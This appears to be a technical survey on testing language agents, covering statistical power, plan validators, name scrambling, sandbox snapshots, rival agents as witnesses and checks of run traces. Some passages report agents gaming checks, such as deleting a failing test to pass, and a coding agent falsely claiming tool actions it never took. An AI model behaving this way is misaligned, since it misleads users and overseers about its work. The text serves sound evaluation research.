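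$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For success rates of 80% and 60%, this gives

$$n = \frac{7.84\times(0.16+0.24)}{0.04} = 78.4,$$

so the tester needs 79 runs of each version, or 158 in total. To distinguish 95% from 90%, the number rises to 432 runs of each. An agent that needs several minutes and many calls to a large model for each run makes this expensive, and it covers only one pair of tasks.

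Running both budgets once on each of many different routes takes less compute, and the comparison then uses only the routes where exactly one run succeeded. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) compares two models this way. Claude Opus 5 solved 28 problems and Claude Opus 4.8 solved 24, with six solved only by Opus 5 and two only by Opus 4.8. If the models were equally good, each of those eight problems would be like a coin toss. A split at least as uneven as six to two would then occur 29% of the time, so solving four more problems is weak evidence of a difference between the models.

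For the booking agent, this plan would show whether a larger budget causes failures in general, but not which routes are affected, because one success and one failure on the same route may be luck. In the same experiment on engineering problems, GPT-6 Astra solved all 25 problems of one set in each of three runs, while there were only 16 that GPT-6 Sol solved in all three. The uncertainty ranges of their first scores overlapped, so one run would not have clearly shown this difference.

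Searching through many wordings for a bad one also raises the chance of a false alarm. A tester who compares 20 harmless rewordings with the original, each at the 5% level, should expect one false alarm. To correct for this, the tester can run the worst rewording again, fixing the number of runs in advance and leaving out the earlier results.

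## Can a planner or a second agent check a language agent?

If a language model answers with a plan in a formal language, testers can check it in much the same way as any other policy. The usual language is PDDL, which researchers also use to write task models for planners. A *validator*, such as VAL, carries out the plan step by step in the task model and rejects it if an action's preconditions don't hold or the final state doesn't meet the goal. It doesn't have to search, so it can check even very long plans quickly. But it only establishes whether a plan works, so testers still need a planner to find out whether a better plan existed.

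*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022), an early planning benchmark for language models, includes a GPT-4 plan that would pass the first check and fail the second. A yellow block was on an orange one, a red block was on a blue one, and the goal was to have orange on red. GPT-4 moved yellow to the table, moved red to the table and then put orange on red, which took six actions. The benchmark counts this as a success because the plan is valid, but four actions would have been enough, since red could have stayed on blue. GPT-4 found valid plans for only 206 of the benchmark's 600 Blocksworld tasks.

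### Scrambled names

Language models have since caught up with planners. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave both the same 360 new tasks from eight benchmark domains, with up to 477 blocks in Blocksworld. Each model had one attempt per task, and VAL checked the plans. The researchers then scrambled the tasks by replacing every meaningful name with a meaningless one. The table shows how many tasks each system solved.

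| System | Original names | Scrambled names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, the strongest planner | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA, an older planner | 204 | 204 |

With the original names, Scorpion Maidu solved 29 more tasks than GPT-5, so it solved at least 29 tasks that GPT-5 failed. Its plans prove that those failures were avoidable. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved at least 11 tasks that Scorpion Maidu didn't. Newer models have replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5, so there are probably fewer and fewer tasks that a general planner solves but for which a leading model finds no plan at all.

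Scrambling is itself a metamorphic relation, and nobody has to judge whether the meaning stayed the same. Each new name stands for exactly one old name, so swapping the names turns any plan for the original task into an equally good plan for the scrambled one. If a model solves the original but fails the scrambled version, its own plan for the original proves, without a planner, that the failure was avoidable. This was true of at least 53 of GPT-5's failures on scrambled tasks and at least 14 of Gemini's. The names may not have caused all of these failures, though, because each model had only one attempt per task and might also have failed the original on a second try.

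The effect of names used to be much larger. According to *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8% of PlanBench's Blocksworld tasks with ordinary names, 52.8% with misleading names and 37.3% with random names. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) scrambled the names in the same 40 Blocksworld tasks in stages. Qwen 2.5-72B, an older model, solved 67.5% of the tasks with the original names, 47.5% with half the names replaced and 40.0% with all of them replaced. A breadth-first search had already solved all 40 tasks, so every failure was avoidable. Only the names changed between versions, so the scrambling helps to explain the failures.

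### When the model plans better than the planner

A planner can show that a plan is wasteful only by finding a better one. In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro on 50 Blocksworld tasks in which every tower contains two of the blocks needed for the goal. They built the tasks so that a formula gives the minimum number of actions. The planner LAMA had 60 seconds for each task.

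| Towers | Gemini 3 Pro | LAMA | Lowest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 110 | 84 | 84 |
| 12 | 182 | 260 | 152 |
| 20 | 302 | 614 | 238 |
| 24 | 356 | no plan | 264 |

Gemini produced 18 valid plans, 13 of which were longer than necessary. LAMA found a better plan for only two of those 13. With 8 towers, LAMA's plan shows that Gemini wasted 26 actions. With 12 towers, Gemini wasted 30, but LAMA's plan was even worse, so a tester who had only LAMA would have missed the wasted actions. An optimal planner with the same time limit finished none of the 50 tasks.

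More time would probably help LAMA. Aras might do better still because it could start from Gemini's plan. The formula settles every case, but it works only for tasks built this way.

### Writing a plan and carrying it out

An agent usually acts one step at a time and sees some of the results before it continues. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the formal model for this setting but hides it from the agent. The agent reads a description in plain English, for instance of a hospital where patients need suitable beds and a discharge leaves a bed dirty. It then calls tools to inspect or change the situation. The hidden model checks every action, and the run ends at once if the agent tries something impossible, such as moving a patient into a bed that isn't free.

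Acting can't be harder than writing the plan in advance, because the agent could use four calls to read the full description, work out a complete plan and then carry it out within the call limit. If a model writes a correct plan for a task but fails the same task as an agent, the plan is proof that the failure was avoidable. With its best prompt, GPT-4o wrote correct plans for 31 of 40 tasks, but it solved only 16 as an agent, so at least 15 of the agent's failures were avoidable.

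Most failed runs ended with an impossible action. Across all the models, the agents checked the current state before only 7.3% of their actions. The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and smaller versions of each, so the success rates are weak evidence of how well current agents would do. The method doesn't depend on the model, so it would work equally well on a newer one.

A hidden model can also establish that no plan exists. Ten further tasks were impossible, and the agents and prompted models correctly reported this in only 32 of 360 runs. The models falsely reported impossibility in only one of 1,440 runs on solvable tasks. An impossible task can't reveal a bug if the testing objective is only to reach the goal. If the objective also includes telling the user that the task is impossible, then carrying on is an avoidable failure.

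### What a planner would need on a real computer

Agents that edit code or use websites seldom have a written model of their environment. The table shows how well three settings meet a planner's requirements.

| Need | Planning benchmark | Coding sandbox | Live website |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effects of each action | written down | found by trying it | found by trying it, with real consequences |
| A goal a program can check | yes | partly, through software tests | seldom |
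| A way back to an earlier state | yes | yes, with a full snapshot | usually not |

A *sandbox* is an isolated copy of a computer where an agent cannot harm anything outside it. Mehta and colleagues showed that a planner does not need a written model if it can try actions in a simulator, and a sandbox can serve as that simulator. But their planner chooses among a handful of actions, while a command line accepts any text, so random sequences of commands would almost never repair a program.

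Restoring an earlier state is also hard. Some coding agents reset their files with Git, which records file versions. *DeltaBox* (2026) notes that this undoes the edits but leaves running programs as they were. A server that the first agent started might still be running with settings that are no longer on the disk. *Agentic Data Environments* (2026) explains that a complete reset may also have to cover databases, terminal sessions and caches.

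Several recent systems do this, most of them built for purposes other than testing:

- *SPROUT* (2026), which trains software agents, forbids background programs, so everything that matters is on the disk at the end of each turn. It saves the disk after every turn, together with the text the agent had received by then.
- *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (2026) trains agents that use a graphical interface. It also saves the memory of running programs, including the browser, and can start several independent runs from one snapshot.
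- *Planarian* (2026) covers remote data as well, so going back can undo both a new file and a change to a database.

Saving and restoring state takes little time compared with the agent's run. *DeltaBox* lists about 1.1 seconds to save and 0.4 seconds to restore for E2B, a sandbox service. Large states can take longer. In *Agentic Data Environments*, saving 2 gigabytes with ordinary containers took about 11 seconds.

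### A second agent as the witness

If a planner can't search the space of possible commands, the tester can use a second language agent instead. The tester saves a snapshot before the first agent starts. If that agent fails, the tester restores the snapshot and gives the second agent the same request, tools and limits. If the second agent succeeds, the failure was avoidable, and the recorded commands show how to avoid it. Kang and colleagues used a second policy in the same way to confirm crashes in simulators.

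The second agent must not have an unfair advantage. If it can search the web and the first agent couldn't, its success doesn't show that the first agent could have succeeded.

Snapshots taken during the run can also help locate the mistake. Suppose an agent fails after 40 turns, and the tester lets the second agent continue from turn 20. If it succeeds, the task was still solvable at that point, so the decisive mistake came later and the tester tries turn 30. If it fails, the tester tries turn 10. About six such steps narrow the search to a single turn. But a failure doesn't prove that the task was already unsolvable. The second agent may just not have been good enough, which would send the search in the wrong direction, so it's worth repeating failed attempts.

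*SWE-Residual* (2026) uses a similar design to study how well coding agents continue from the state an earlier agent left. It replays the first agent's commands in a fresh environment, saves the files and running programs, and starts each new agent from its own copy. The new agent gets the original request but no notes from the first agent. Before using a state, the researchers check that an agent can work in it and that the task's tests still run. They count a failure only if the tests returned a result, because a broken testing environment could otherwise look like an agent's mistake.

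If a later agent completes the task from the state where the first agent stopped, the first agent hadn't made the task impossible and could have succeeded by continuing. If no later agent completes it, the task may still have been solvable at the start.

### When both agents fail

A task that both agents fail may still be solvable. Suppose an agent fails 100 tasks, of which 60 are solvable, and a second agent solves 30 of those 60. This confirms 30 bugs, but the tester can't tell that 30 of the remaining 70 failures are also bugs.

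A third agent may add little if all three learned from similar data, which is probably why rival policies confirmed so few failures in Sokoban. For language agents, a rival from another company is therefore a better choice than a second version of the same model. If the task comes from a software bug that a developer has already fixed, the developer's repair is also a witness that the task can be solved, and it doesn't depend on any agent.

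### When the success check is loose

A planner's witness is reliable because a validator checks every step, but a second agent's witness is only as reliable as the check on its result. Suppose the task is to repair a program, and the check is that all its tests pass. The second agent could pass the check by deleting the failing test. The tester would then report that the first agent's failure was avoidable, although nobody has shown that the program can be repaired.

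Trying more agents makes this worse. Suppose a task is impossible but each attempt has a 5% chance of fooling the check. After ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one has done so is

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 40\%.$$

Out of 100 impossible tasks, about 40 would appear as bugs. Additional attempts therefore find more real bugs but also produce more false ones. The tester can reduce the false ones by checking successful runs more strictly than failed ones, for example with tests that no agent could see or change.

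A loose check can also hide the first agent's failures, since an agent that passes by cheating never reaches the second stage. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues point out a related gap in benchmarks for web and software agents, which usually check only the final state. An agent can reach the right state through a step it should never have taken. If a check is too strict and accepts only one of two good repairs, the first agent may fail without having made a mistake.

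### Searching for difficult conversations

Snapshots also let testers search for difficult situations, as fuzzers do in simulators. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) tests agents in conversation with a simulated user. It saves the complete state, including the tools and their data, just before each of the user's replies, and then tries different replies from that point. Suppose a conversation has 12 turns and the tester wants five new versions of the last two. Branching from a snapshot takes 10 turns, while starting over each time would take 60.

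The saved states play the same role as a fuzzer's pool. The tool also favours variety, like the diversity searches for game and robot policies. A failure after branching may have been unavoidable, because the new reply can make the task impossible, for instance if the customer now refuses every available flight. The reply can also change the goal, in which case the success check must change too. A second agent could start from the same snapshot with the same new reply, and where it succeeded, it would confirm that the first agent's failure was a bug.

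### Checking the record of a run

An agent can complete a task and still make false statements about how it did so. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary*, studied bug reports from the coding agents Codex and Gemini-CLI and from LangChain and CrewAI, which developers use to build agents. They found 255 failures that depend both on a particular response from the model and on how the *harness*, the software around the model, handles it.

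In 108 of these, the largest group, the agent seemed to work normally and nothing warned the user. The researchers call these *silent errors*. Only 71 reports described a crash. The real share of silent errors is probably higher, because users can only report errors they notice.

In 20 cases the model made up a fact about the user's system or its own work, and 18 of those were silent. In one case, Codex reported that it had started an application, opened the browser's developer tools, cleared the network log and inspected a request. The user had never given it access to those tools, and the harness had no record of the calls. If the code worked anyway, a check of the final state would have found nothing wrong.

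Chen and colleagues propose that future test oracles compare an agent's claims with the *trace*, the record of what it did. For a claim such as "I ran the tests and they all passed", the check could work like this:

1. Find the claim in the agent's report.
2. Look for a matching command in the log that the harness wrote.
3. Check that the recorded output shows all the tests passing.
4. Check that the agent didn't change the code afterwards.

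If the log is complete and contains no such command, the claim is false. A policy that took the same actions but left out the claim would have done better, so the tester doesn't need a planner or a second agent to show that this failure was avoidable.

The first step, extracting the claims, is the weakest. A language model doing it may mistake "the tests should pass" for a report that they passed. If a harness required the agent to attach the number of a logged command to every claim, an ordinary program could do most of the checking.

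Traces can also reveal forbidden steps. A company might require a manager's approval before any booking above 500 euros, a rule that works like a precondition in a planning model. Testers can write such rules for a few risky actions without modelling everything else. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues suggest running this kind of check before an action takes effect, so that the agent can correct itself.

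Many silent errors would still pass a trace check. In 67 of the 255 reports, the model ignored an instruction, and 54 of those errors were silent. A trace check can catch such an error only if someone has turned the instruction into a rule. In another silent error, Codex's harness shortened a long conversation and left out the edits the agent had already made, so the agent drew up a new plan and stopped to wait for the user. Every entry in that log could be accurate, so checking the entries might not reveal the error.

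### How far the checks carry over

Language agents are in some ways easier to check than the policies in earlier experiments. Restoring a sandbox takes seconds, several companies offer capable agents that can act as rivals, and the same rival can try a coding task, a booking or a spreadsheet without new training. The checks should therefore transfer best to software tasks in a closed sandbox with strict tests.

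Elsewhere, vague goals are the biggest obstacle. Suppose a user asks an agent to delete old backups, and the hidden check requires it to delete everything older than 30 days. The first agent chooses 60 days and fails, while the second happens to choose 30 and passes. The failure was avoidable only in the sense of a seed-bug, because nothing in the request favoured 30 days over 60. Perhaps the agent should have asked the user which cutoff to use. To test for that, the success check has to accept a sensible question as a good result.

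Restoring a snapshot can't undo side effects outside the sandbox, such as a sent email or a payment. Testers can replace email and payment services with imitations, but an imitation may behave differently from the real service. *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* describes a system that closes existing network connections when it restores a state, even with a complete snapshot, and warns that the system's checks can't prove two restored states equivalent. If an outside service answers the second agent differently, that agent may succeed because its conditions were easier.

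Most of the cost comes from running the agents. If an agent fails 100 of 500 tasks and the tester allows up to five more attempts at each failed task, those attempts can add 500 runs, as many as the original test. It makes sense to rerun the original agent first and stop at the first success that passes a strict check.
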